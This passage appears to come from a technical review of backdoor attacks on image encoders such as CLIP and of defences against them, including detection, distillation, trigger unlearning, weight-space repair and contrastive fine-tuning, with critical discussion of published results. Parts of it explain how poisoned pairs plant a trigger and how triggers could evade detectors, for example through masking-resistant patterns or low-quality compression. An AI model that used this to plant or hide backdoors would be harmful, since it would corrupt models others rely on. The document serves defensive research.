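A fifth test used an attack on LLaVA-1.5 that places a faint trigger over the whole image. BackdoorIDS found 97% of the triggered inputs, while DeDe found 7%. About half of the DRUPE inputs that BackdoorIDS missed did not activate the backdoor.

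The main problem is that the method rejects between a sixth and more than a quarter of clean inputs, which would make most services unusable. Huang and colleagues report that using more of the early embeddings to set the radius brings these false alarms close to zero while still detecting more triggers than competing methods. The results in the table do not use that setting, so they may understate how practical the method is.

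A trigger that survives heavy masking should defeat BackdoorIDS. An attacker who controls training could repeat a faint pattern across the image and teach the encoder to respond even when only a quarter of it is visible. The embedding would then barely change throughout the sequence, and DBSCAN would find one cluster. A trigger small enough to fit inside one of the 256 patches can also escape detection, because there is a 25% chance that the sequence never masks it. CTRL may be difficult to detect because its triggered embeddings keep some of the original content, so they may drift as soon as masking begins, as clean ones do.

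BackdoorIDS and the Platonic defence have different weaknesses. A backdoor in another encoder does not affect BackdoorIDS, and a target close to the true subject should affect it less, because the early embeddings are still unusually stable. A pattern that survives masking still produces an embedding that does not match clean references, which is what the Platonic defence checks. An attacker would find it harder to evade both methods than either one alone, but rejecting every input that either flags would also cause more false alarms.

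Ordinary image compression can also prevent detection. BackdoorIDS stopped detecting BadCLIP's triggers on the vision transformer when the JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail in high-resolution images. If the trigger still works after compression, an attacker could avoid detection by saving the image at low quality.

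## Repairing a released encoder or its embeddings

Flagging a triggered input leaves the backdoor in the encoder, but a developer who has the weights can try to remove it. A successful repair lowers the ASR and keeps the embeddings useful. Randomizing the weights would remove the backdoor, but also everything the encoder has learned. The embeddings must stay useful even for tasks the defender has never seen, because the defender cannot know whether others will use a public encoder to classify traffic signs, food or house numbers.

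Most repairs change the encoder's weights. A few, such as the Platonic defence's denoiser, leave the weights unchanged and correct each embedding the encoder outputs.

### Why fine-tuning with labels is a poor fit

Developers usually adapt a network by fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small labelled dataset. The labels describe a single task, so training reinforces only the features that separate that task's classes. An encoder fine-tuned on traffic signs may lose its ability to distinguish cats from dogs. Fine-tuning also doesn't target the backdoor, because the clean training images don't contain the trigger and the loss therefore doesn't depend on how the encoder treats triggered inputs. The backdoor weakens only if training happens to disturb the weights that produce it.

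A developer who needs the encoder for only one task may accept the loss of generality. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang et al. (2025) repaired CLIP with a few clean images from the downstream task. They tuned only 0.27% of its parameters and reduced the attack success rate on ImageNet from 89.70% to 2.76%.

A general-purpose encoder needs a repair that works without class labels. CleanCLIP, for example, fine-tunes on captioned images. Another option is to continue contrastive training on unlabelled images, but training on a small set can still erase much of what the encoder had learned.

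### MIMIC: copying the encoder into an empty one

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), an earlier defence for classifiers, fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean data, then uses the copy as the teacher and the original backdoored model as the student.

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, found that distilling from a fine-tuned teacher works less well for self-supervised encoders, because the teacher forgets useful features and still has the backdoor. Their method, MIMIC, instead uses the suspect encoder itself as the teacher and trains a student with the same architecture from random weights.

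MIMIC first decides how closely the student should imitate each layer. For layer $l$, it estimates the mutual information $m_l$ between the layer's output and the final embedding on clean images. It then sets the layer's weight to

$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar m}{\sigma(m)}$$

where $\bar m$ and $\sigma(m)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all layers, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. Suppose that four layers have estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the weights are 0.47, 0.73, 1.00 and 1.80. The student has to imitate the last layer most closely.

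Training then minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$ on the clean images:

- $L_0$ is the cosine distance between the teacher's and the student's embeddings of the same image.
- $L_1$ is the ordinary contrastive loss, which the student could also learn from without a teacher.
- $L_2$ compares where the two networks respond within the image. For each layer, MIMIC adds up the strength of all channels at every position, which gives a map $a_l$ for the teacher and $a'_l$ for the student.

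The third term is

$$L_2 = \sum_l \beta_l \left\| \frac{a_l}{\|a_l\|} - \frac{a'_l}{\|a'_l\|} \right\|$$

The defender needs 2,000 clean images (4% of CIFAR-10's training set), which can be unlabelled. The attack success rate still fell when a quarter of these images were poisoned.

### Where MIMIC assumes the useful knowledge is

MIMIC assumes that the encoder's benign knowledge is mostly in its last layers and that the backdoor stays inactive on clean images. Han and colleagues support the first assumption with a theorem that mutual information with the embedding never decreases from one layer to the next.

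The theorem holds only because it allows for equality. The encoder computes the embedding from each layer's output in turn, so every layer's output fully determines the embedding, and in principle all layers have the same mutual information with it. The increase that Han and colleagues measured probably comes from their estimator, a small neural network that gives a lower bound on mutual information and may detect simple relations more easily than complicated ones.

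They also found that mutual information stayed close to zero in every layer when the images carried the trigger. This doesn't locate the backdoor either, because if all triggered images have nearly the same embedding, that embedding contains almost no information for any layer to share.

The layer weights may still help in practice, since the ASR rose when Han and colleagues removed them. Random starting weights are not enough on their own, because a student trained without $L_2$ and the layer weights had an ASR of 69.04%. It is unclear how a backdoor can pass through clean images to a student with random starting weights. Some clean images may partly activate the backdoor, or a network trained on 2,000 images may react strongly to any large white square, which was the trigger here. Training a student in the same way from a clean teacher would help distinguish these explanations.

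### MIMIC's results

Han and colleagues tested MIMIC on BadEncoder and on SSLBKD, the patch attack by Saha and colleagues. They adapted seven other defences to work without labels and gave each the same 2,000 images. The table shows four of these, with results averaged over six combinations of training data and downstream task. Like MIMIC, MEDIC distils into an untrained student. The DECREE row shows a repair that uses the trigger DECREE finds.

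| Repair | ASR, BadEncoder | Clean accuracy, BadEncoder | ASR, SSLBKD | Clean accuracy, SSLBKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 76.3% | 50.7% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.5% | 68.2% | 16.9% | 70.4% |
| NAD | 18.7% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 70.8% |
| MEDIC | 14.0% | 65.8% | 10.6% | 66.3% |
| DECREE | 78.1% | 68.7% | 14.7% | 65.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.1% | 76.8% | 9.8% | 74.5% |

NAD left about the same ASR as plain fine-tuning, as expected if its teacher still has the backdoor. MEDIC had a lower ASR than either but lost about ten percentage points of accuracy against BadEncoder, so MIMIC's main advantage over MEDIC is accuracy.

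Average accuracy did not fall after MIMIC, but the change varied by task. Against BadEncoder, accuracy rose by about seven points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and fell by two to four points on each of the other tasks. SVHN also had the highest remaining ASR, at 12.3% and 18.1%. Han and colleagues note that classifiers on clean encoders also assign roughly 10–20% of these triggered inputs to the target class, so the backdoor may not account for all of the remaining ASR.

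A defender who is unsure whether an encoder has a backdoor also needs to know what the repair does to a clean one. Han and colleagues report accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% after applying MIMIC to clean encoders. They report the same three figures, to the second decimal place, for repaired encoders that had been backdoored with BadEncoder. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to agree this exactly on three tasks, so the results for clean encoders need confirmation.

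### SSLDefender: recovering a trigger and unlearning it

Like the repair in SSL-Cleanse, *SSLDefender* finds a trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues assume that a search can find a pattern that activates the backdoor. The pattern doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger as long as it has a similar effect.

The search builds on DECREE's idea that a trigger makes the embeddings of unrelated images similar. Several small generator networks turn random noise into candidate triggers. If $S_i$ is the average similarity of images stamped with generator $i$'s trigger, the search minimises

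$$\sum_i \left[\max(0,\ \epsilon_i - S_i) - \eta I_i\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is a similarity threshold between 0 and 1, $I_i$ is the estimated mutual information between the trigger and random noise, and $\eta$ sets its weight. With a threshold of 0.8, a similarity of 0.5 costs 0.3, and any similarity above 0.8 costs nothing. The second term encourages the generators to produce varied patterns. (The paper defines similarity with a minus sign, which would push the embeddings apart in this formula. The version here follows the verbal description.)

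SSLDefender then fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored encoder on clean images to serve as the teacher. The backdoored encoder is the student. Its loss is

$$\alpha\,W(S_{\text{clean}}, S_{\text{trig}}) + \beta\,W(S_{\text{clean}}, T_{\text{clean}})$$

where $S$ and $T$ stand for the student's and the teacher's embeddings, on clean images or on images with the recovered trigger. $W$ is a sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two groups of embeddings onto random lines and compares their sorted values. The first term removes the trigger's effect, and the second preserves the encoder's usefulness.

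The distance compares whole groups of embeddings, so it can be zero even when an image and its triggered copy have different embeddings. Suppose a clean dog image lies at 0 and a clean truck image at 1. If the trigger moves the dog to 1 and the truck to 0, the two groups are identical and the distance is zero, although both triggered embeddings are wrong. DRUPE already matches the two distributions, so the first term might change a DRUPE encoder very little. Zhang and colleagues did not test DRUPE.

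SSLDefender reduced the ASR to below 9% for every attack tested. For a BadEncoder backdoor in a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 99.6% to 1.0%, while accuracy changed from 80.4% to 80.0%. Accuracy fell more with some other attacks, dropping from 74.8% to 64.4% for CorruptEncoder in the same setting. SSLDefender also reduced the ASR of a frequency trigger from 89.8% to 0.6%, which suggests that its search is not limited to compact patches.

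Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of the loss separately on BadEncoder:

| Loss | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.9% | 81.0% |
| First term only | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| Second term only | 65.3% | 79.1% |
| Both terms | 0.6% | 81.2% |

Imitating the fine-tuned teacher preserves accuracy but leaves most of the backdoor in place, so the unlearning step does most of the work.

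The clean images used for the repair came from the test set, so the encoder may have trained on some of the images used to measure its accuracy. When the defender's images came from other datasets, the ASR for BadEncoder was 6–8% instead of 1.9%, and accuracy was 3–11 points lower. This is closer to the situation of a developer who downloads an encoder without its training data.

Some of the reported error margins are also impossible. The ASR of 0.58% (rounded to 0.6% in the table) is reported with a standard deviation of 2.09 over five runs. Because an ASR cannot be negative, five runs with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 1.3. The averages may still be right, but the margins are not a reliable measure of how much the repair varies between runs.

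### Unlearning a trigger that the defender planted

Searching for the attacker's trigger is slow and may fail. A defender can instead plant a second backdoor, using a known patch as the trigger, and then train the encoder to ignore that patch. The planting step works much as in BadEncoder. The training step pulls the embeddings of patched images back towards those of their clean versions and away from the target. The defender hopes that this also weakens the attacker's unknown trigger.

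This assumes that different triggers share a mechanism inside the encoder, such as a general tendency for a small pattern to override the rest of the image. The idea comes from encoders with several backdoors, where unlearning one trigger can weaken the others. But similar patches planted by one attacker with one procedure are more likely to share a mechanism than, for example, a defender's patch and an unknown attacker's frequency trigger.

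Zhang and colleagues provide a useful check on the broader claim that unlearning any trigger makes an encoder safer. They replaced SSLDefender's recovered trigger with three arbitrary ones and repeated the unlearning:

| Trigger used for unlearning | ASR of BadEncoder afterwards |
|---|---|
| No repair | 99.0% |
| Arbitrary trigger 1 | 41.4% |
| Arbitrary trigger 2 | 51.3% |
| Arbitrary trigger 3 | 77.4% |
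| Recovered trigger | 1.9% |

Unlearning an unrelated pattern weakens the backdoor, but not nearly enough. The test does not rule out the implanting method, because the three arbitrary triggers had not been implanted first. If a pattern barely changes the embedding, the encoder has little to unlearn. Implanting the pattern may activate the mechanism it shares with the attacker's backdoor, so that training can suppress that mechanism. If so, the implanting step is essential, and the method should work best when the defender's trigger resembles the attacker's.

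### Moving away from the backdoor in weight space

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* introduces Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), a repair method that does not search for a trigger. It looks for different weights that still work on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on a particular arrangement of weights and that the new weights will not preserve it.

TSC uses the fact that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, gives a network with different weights but the same output. But averaging the weights of two such networks can produce one that no longer works.

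Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two hidden neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The neurons' incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are their outgoing weights, so the network outputs $x$. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, and the network still outputs $x$. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives a network with only zero weights, which always outputs 0.

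In its first stage, TSC makes a copy of the backdoored encoder and reorders the neurons so that corresponding positions in the two networks respond as differently as possible. It then connects the original weights $\theta_A$ and the reordered weights $\theta_B$ with a curve:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\theta_C + t^2\theta_B$$

Each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 gives the weights of one network. TSC adjusts only $\theta_C$, training it on clean images so that networks along the curve perform well. Nothing in this training preserves the backdoor, so the networks between the two ends should lose it. For self-supervised encoders, TSC uses the network at $t = 0.25$, whose weights are 56% $\theta_A$, 38% $\theta_C$ and 6% $\theta_B$.

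This network also loses some clean accuracy. To recover that accuracy without restoring the backdoor, the second stage reorders the network's neurons to match the backdoored encoder's as closely as possible, trains another curve between the two, and again picks a point near the backdoored end.

One round did not remove the backdoor in a test on a supervised classifier, so TSC fine-tunes the resulting model slightly and repeats both stages. It uses two rounds for encoders and three for classifiers. Using more rounds or a $t$ closer to 0.5 removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more.

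A theorem in the paper shows that misaligning the two ends raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve. A higher bound allows a higher loss on triggered images but does not guarantee one. The same bound applies to clean images, so the theorem cannot explain why the backdoor weakens more than performance on clean images does. That explanation depends on training the curve only on clean images, and the evidence for it is experimental.

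An older repair, mode connectivity repair (MCR), connects the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned version of itself. The two are so similar that the backdoor can survive along the entire curve. For a CLIP image encoder attacked with BadEncoder, a comparison using classifiers trained on the embeddings gave these results:

| Downstream task | ASR before | ASR, MCR | ASR, TSC | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, TSC |
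|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Food photographs | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.0% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Everyday objects (VOC2007) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 76.1% | 78.4% |

With zero-shot classification, accuracy on food photographs fell further, from 67.7% to 61.7%. This repair also used all of MS-COCO, about 120,000 images with five captions each, which is far more data than the other repairs used. Many MS-COCO images show everyday objects, which may be why accuracy rose on VOC2007.

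For SimCLR encoders, the defender had 5% of the clean training data. TSC brought the ASR below 11% on all six combinations of training data and task. MCR failed on the two with house numbers but did better than TSC on some of the others. On the encoder trained on ImageNet, TSC lowered accuracy by six to eight points on every task.

The paper also tests an attacker who expects this defence, trains a whole curve of backdoored networks and releases the network at one end. It reports that TSC still removed the backdoor. This is stronger evidence than Han and colleagues give for MIMIC, because the adaptive attack they tested had an ASR of only 33.3% before any repair.

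### Three repairs on the same attack

All three papers include BadEncoder encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and the same downstream tasks, so their results can stand side by side:

| Task | Repair | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | MIMIC | 99.1% | 1.4% | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| Traffic signs | SSLDefender | 98.8% | 0.6% | 82.0% | 79.6% |
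| Traffic signs | TSC | 98.8% | 1.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |
| STL10 | MIMIC | 99.7% | 8.9% | 76.0% | 72.2% |
| STL10 | SSLDefender | 100.0% | 3.1% | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| STL10 | TSC | 99.7% | 4.4% | 76.7% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | MIMIC | 99.0% | 12.3% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| House numbers | SSLDefender | 98.9% | 6.0% | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| House numbers | TSC | 98.7% | 10.3% | 63.1% | 64.1% |

The repairs make quite different assumptions about the backdoor, yet all of them nearly eliminate BadEncoder's backdoor on traffic signs. Even fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate on traffic signs to 5.0% in the test by Han and colleagues. A repair's success against BadEncoder is therefore weak evidence for the assumption behind it.

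Which repair looks best also depends on how well researchers ran the competing methods. On traffic signs, Han and colleagues report 77.0% accuracy after fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues report only 44.8%. For NAD, they report 78.9% and 54.5%, respectively. SSLDefender's large lead over these methods may be due as much to poorly tuned baselines as to the repair itself.

### Correcting individual attention heads

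Many versions of CLIP use a transformer as the image encoder. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, followed by a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so one can write the final representation as a sum of their contributions.

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this decomposition to find which parts a backdoor affects. Patch triggers mainly changed the contributions of attention heads, while triggers that cover the whole image mainly changed those of MLPs. The affected heads were mostly in the last layer. These findings suggest repairing only the contributions of the affected heads.

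In an invented two-dimensional example, the first dimension stands for "truck" and the second for "dog". For a dog photo, one head normally contributes (0, 0.5) and everything else contributes (0.1, 0.5), for a total of (0.1, 1.0). The trigger changes the head's contribution to (1.5, 0), so the total becomes (1.6, 0.5), which points mostly towards "truck". If the defender replaces that contribution with the head's average over clean images, say (0.2, 0.2), the total becomes (0.3, 0.7), which points towards "dog" again.

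This kind of repair assumes that the backdoor affects only a few heads and that the rest still describe the image correctly. The findings on patch triggers support the first assumption. The effect of image-wide triggers lies mainly in the MLPs, so correcting heads would miss most of it.

MIMIC assumes that the last layers hold most of the benign knowledge and makes the student imitate them most closely. But in CLIP, *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* finds most of the affected heads in the last layer. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Han and colleagues used ResNet-18, which has no attention heads, and imitated it only on clean images. Still, a layer can be important for both ordinary features and the backdoor.

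### Why a low ASR does not show that the backdoor is gone

A classifier assigns an image to one class, so the ASR can fall to zero while the trigger still has a large effect on the embedding. Suppose that a classifier picks the class with the highest similarity:

| Dog photo | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "truck" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog |
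| With the trigger, before repair | 0.20 | 0.95 | Truck |
| With the trigger, after repair | 0.60 | 0.55 | Dog |

If all images behaved like this one, the ASR would fall from 100% to zero. Yet the trigger still raises the similarity to "truck" from 0.10 to 0.55, and a small further change would bring the attack back. An attacker might strengthen the trigger at test time, as CTRL does, or another developer might train a classifier with a slightly different boundary. The ASR also misses triggered embeddings that have moved to a different wrong place, as in Jia and colleagues' test with a second truck photograph.

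Developers often fine-tune a downloaded encoder for their own task, which could also revive the backdoor. In each round of TSC, the final curve connects the repaired network to the one it started from, and performance on clean images stays fairly good along the curve. Training on clean images would therefore do little to stop the weights from moving back towards the backdoored ones, though ordinary fine-tuning may not move them in that direction. MIMIC's student starts from random weights, so it may be less exposed to this risk, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether its backdoor returns.

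A more convincing test would compare each image's embedding with that of its triggered copy and report accuracy on triggered images as well as the ASR. It would repeat these measurements with stronger triggers, and again after further fine-tuning on clean data and on slightly poisoned data.

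## Changing the contrastive objective for image and text models

CLIP learns from image-caption pairs, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to images and giving them false captions. The contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of these images and captions together, as it does for any other pair. Some defences change the loss, either during pre-training (the initial training on web data) to keep the model from linking the trigger to the false captions, or during later fine-tuning to weaken that link.

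### How a false caption becomes a link

In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity of image $j$ and caption $k$. The image half of CLIP's loss is InfoNCE with the batch's captions as candidates. For image $j$ it is $-\log p_{jj}$, where

$$p_{jk} = \frac{e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{s_{jm}/\tau}}$$

is the probability that the model gives to caption $k$. The derivatives show how strongly training changes each similarity:

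$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial s_{jj}} = -\frac{1-p_{jj}}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial s_{jk}} = \frac{p_{jk}}{\tau}\quad (k \neq j)$$

If a clean dog photo's caption already has a probability of 0.9, the loss pulls the photo towards that caption with strength $0.1/\tau$. If a dog photo with a trigger has the caption "a photo of a banana", that caption might have a probability of 0.01, so the pull is $0.99/\tau$, about ten times as strong. The loss pulls hardest on the pairs that fit worst, which include false pairs.

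The contrastive objective pulls every feature in an image towards its caption. Suppose images of a dog, a car and a house all contain the trigger and have banana captions. Training moves the features of each object towards "banana" once, and the trigger three times. Thousands of correctly captioned images of dogs, cars and houses then move the objects' features back, but no clean image contains the trigger, so nothing reverses its link to "banana".

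Bansal and colleagues, who developed the defence CleanCLIP, pre-trained for 64 epochs, so 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million pulled in the same direction 4,800 times. This was enough for an attack success rate of 95.3%. The poisoned pairs also rarely interfere with each other. Two in the same batch would push each other's banana captions away, but even with 1,500 poisoned pairs, a batch of 128 contained 0.06 of them on average.

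### CleanCLIP: comparing images with images and captions with captions

Bansal and colleagues reasoned that the link should weaken if the image encoder and the text encoder each had to learn without the other. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs with

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}\right)$$

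The first term is the ordinary CLIP loss. The within-image term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ is a contrastive loss on altered copies of the images, much like SimCLR's. The within-text term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ does the same for captions, using copies with some words swapped, deleted or replaced by synonyms. Both weights are 1 by default.

The within-image term doesn't use captions, so an association with "banana" does not help to reduce it. The encoder has to arrange images by what they show. But the clean images don't contain the trigger, so this term affects the encoder's response to the trigger only indirectly, by changing weights that also process the trigger.

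The main test used 100,000 clean pairs, or 3.3% of the pre-training data, for ten epochs. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet after fine-tuning with each part of the loss:

| Attack | No defence | CLIP loss only | Within-image and within-text terms only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Slight warp | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
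| Patch, clean-label | 83.6% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% |

The CLIP loss alone hardly affects the backdoor. Using only the two new terms nearly removes it, but zero-shot accuracy falls from about 19% to 11–13% because nothing keeps images aligned with their captions. CleanCLIP keeps accuracy between 18.1% and 19.0%, but with a higher ASR of around 10%.

CleanCLIP also improved the embeddings. In their slides, Bansal and colleagues give the distance between the embeddings of images and their triggered versions after each kind of fine-tuning. In terms of cosine similarity, fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone raised the poisoned model's similarity only from 0.19 to 0.21, while CleanCLIP raised it to about 0.72, compared with 0.80 for a clean model. For this trigger, which covers the whole image with faint noise, CleanCLIP therefore restores most of the embedding as well as the predicted class.

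Patches need more clean data than the other triggers. With 10,000 pairs, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 53.0% for the patch but only 0.2% for the warp. With 50,000 pairs, the patch's ASR was still 50.3%. The source of the data also matters. Fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs from MS-COCO instead of the original web collection lowered average accuracy from 18.9% to 15.1% and left the patch with an ASR of 29.3%.

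Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Cleaning it with 250,000 pairs reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. This test is more realistic because the first models were too inaccurate for practical use. However, an ASR of 17% would still be a problem for most systems.

Training on poisoned data with the combined loss from the start stopped only the clean-label attack. The ASR was still 90.7% for the patch, 99.2% for the noise and 88.4% for the warp. CleanCLIP therefore depends on fine-tuning with data that contains few or no false pairs.

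### Models pre-trained with the same terms

Many developers add within-image and within-text losses to pre-training because these losses improve zero-shot accuracy. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) found in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* that CleanCLIP is much less effective on models trained this way.

They trained some models with the CLIP loss alone and others with both kinds of loss, on collections of 3 million and 6 million pairs. An attacker's patch was on 0.05% of the images, and the ASR was above 99% in every case. They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs with up to 14 learning rates, and recorded the best accuracy among models with an ASR of at most 5%:

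| Pre-training pairs | Pre-training loss | Accuracy before cleaning | Best accuracy with ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | CLIP loss | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| 3 million | CLIP loss and added terms | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 6 million | CLIP loss | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| 6 million | CLIP loss and added terms | 23.9% | 13.1% |

In the last row, cleaning reduces the model's accuracy by 45%. Verma and colleagues deliberately chose models with similar starting accuracies, so the difference does not come from one model starting out better. The batch sizes did differ (256 for the CLIP loss and 128 for the combination), so batch size remains a possible explanation.

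The pattern also held for OpenAI's CLIP when it was poisoned by fine-tuning. After cleaning, the model lost 17% of its accuracy if the poisoning used the CLIP loss and 33% if it used the combination. For clean-label attacks on models trained from scratch, cleaning raised accuracy by 10% with the CLIP loss and lowered it by 16% with the combination.

One possible reason is that a model pre-trained with the added terms already has a low loss on them. Fine-tuning with the same terms would then produce small gradients and leave the backdoor mostly intact, unless the learning rate were high enough to damage the rest of the model. Verma and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

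Their cleaning results are also better than a defender could expect, since they measured the ASR after every epoch and picked the best model, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. When the fine-tuning data still contained a few poisoned pairs, CleanCLIP worked only on the models pre-trained with the CLIP loss alone. Someone who downloads a model without knowing how its developer trained it therefore cannot tell whether CleanCLIP would work on it with such data.

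### Triggers unlike the altered copies

CleanCLIP makes its altered images with AutoAugment, a collection of strong distortions. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) suspected that AutoAugment removes some triggers because its distortions resemble them. The usual test triggers are random noise, and some of the distortions are noise-like. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the noise with regular patterns: coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles, and the word "Watermarked" in red.

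An experiment with the stripe overlay supports their explanation. CleanCLIP reduced the overlay's ASR only to 61.8%. When they added stripes to the distortions, the overlay's ASR fell to 0.1%, but the text watermark's ASR fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. CleanCLIP seems to teach the encoder to ignore particular kinds of pattern, and a defender cannot list every pattern an attacker might choose.

Singh and colleagues go further and claim that CleanCLIP's added terms do not remove the backdoor. When the trigger was a patch of stripes, raising the weight of these terms to as much as 1,000 barely changed the ASR. Raising the learning rate by half, however, reduced the ASR from 62.3% to 16.8% and accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%. They conclude that CleanCLIP works by moving the model's weights away from their poisoned values in an arbitrary direction.

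This claim is too broad for triggers made of noise. Bansal and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda_2$ steadily reduced the ASR of the noise overlay, with little change in accuracy. Verma and colleagues tried many learning rates with the CLIP loss alone, but none removed a noise patch without greatly reducing accuracy. The added terms appear to help when the distortions resemble the trigger and to do little otherwise.

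### PAR: moving away from the suspect embeddings

If distance from the poisoned model removes backdoors, a defender can make that distance part of the loss. Singh and colleagues do this in PAR, short for "Perturb and Recover". It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the suspect image encoder and measures how far the encoder under repair, $f$, has moved on a batch of clean images:

$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\|f(x_j)-f_0(x_j)\right\|_2^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_j),f_0(x_j)\big)$$

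$S_{\text{text}}$ is the same quantity for the text encoder. Both run from 0 to 4. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \frac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{image}} + S_{\text{text}}\right)$$

except that each distance drops out once it exceeds a threshold, which is 2.15 by default. At that point the average cosine similarity between old and new embeddings is 1 − 2.15/2 = −0.075, so they are roughly perpendicular. In training, the CLIP loss first rises as the embeddings move away, then falls again when the distance terms switch off and the model relearns to match images with captions. The ASR drops in both phases. PAR uses only mild changes to the images, some noise and a small blank patch, so it depends less on guessing the trigger's appearance.

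A large distance does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If the last layers of both encoders change sign, every embedding points in the opposite direction and both distances reach their maximum of 4, but all similarities between images and captions stay the same, including those between triggered images and "banana". The loss does not rule out this solution. PAR's success depends on training not finding it or anything close to it, and the evidence for that is experimental.

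The large shift also breaks any classifier trained on the old embeddings and any search index that stores them, so the developer has to rebuild these after the repair. Zero-shot use avoids this problem because PAR updates the text encoder at the same time.

Singh and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's CLIP with 2,000 triggered pairs among 400,000 and cleaned it with 250,000 others. They tuned both CleanCLIP and PAR on the striped patch, then used the same settings for every attack. On the ResNet-50 version, the results for ImageNet were:

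| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Text watermark | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Slight warp | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP's optimised patch | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

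Both methods reduced accuracy from about 57–59% to 53–54%. PAR removes more of the backdoor at the same accuracy, but the attack still works in several rows. The result for the striped patch also varied noticeably, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points over three runs.

CleanCLIP's effectiveness against BadCLIP depends heavily on its settings. The BadCLIP paper reports an attack success rate of 89.6% after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues used better settings and got less than half that rate, with nearly the same accuracy. A defender who does not know the trigger would have trouble finding those settings.

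On a vision transformer, PAR left an ASR of 50.1% for the striped patch and 37.3% for the text watermark. The triangles had an ASR of 15.9% in zero-shot classification, but when the same model retrieved captions for images, a caption about the target was among the top five for 91.5% of the images with triangles. The two figures measure different things, since appearing in the top five is easier than ranking first. They suggest that the trigger still moves images towards "banana", but usually not far enough to change the predicted class.

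A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor and more accuracy. So does synthetic data. Singh and colleagues cleaned the transformer with pictures from an image generator and the captions that went with them, which a defender can produce without trusting any web page:

| Clean data | Striped patch, ASR | Striped patch, accuracy | Text watermark, ASR | Text watermark, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
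| 250,000 real pairs | 50.1% | 54.4% | 37.3% | 56.1% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% | 5.9% | 49.5% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% | 5.2% | 49.3% |

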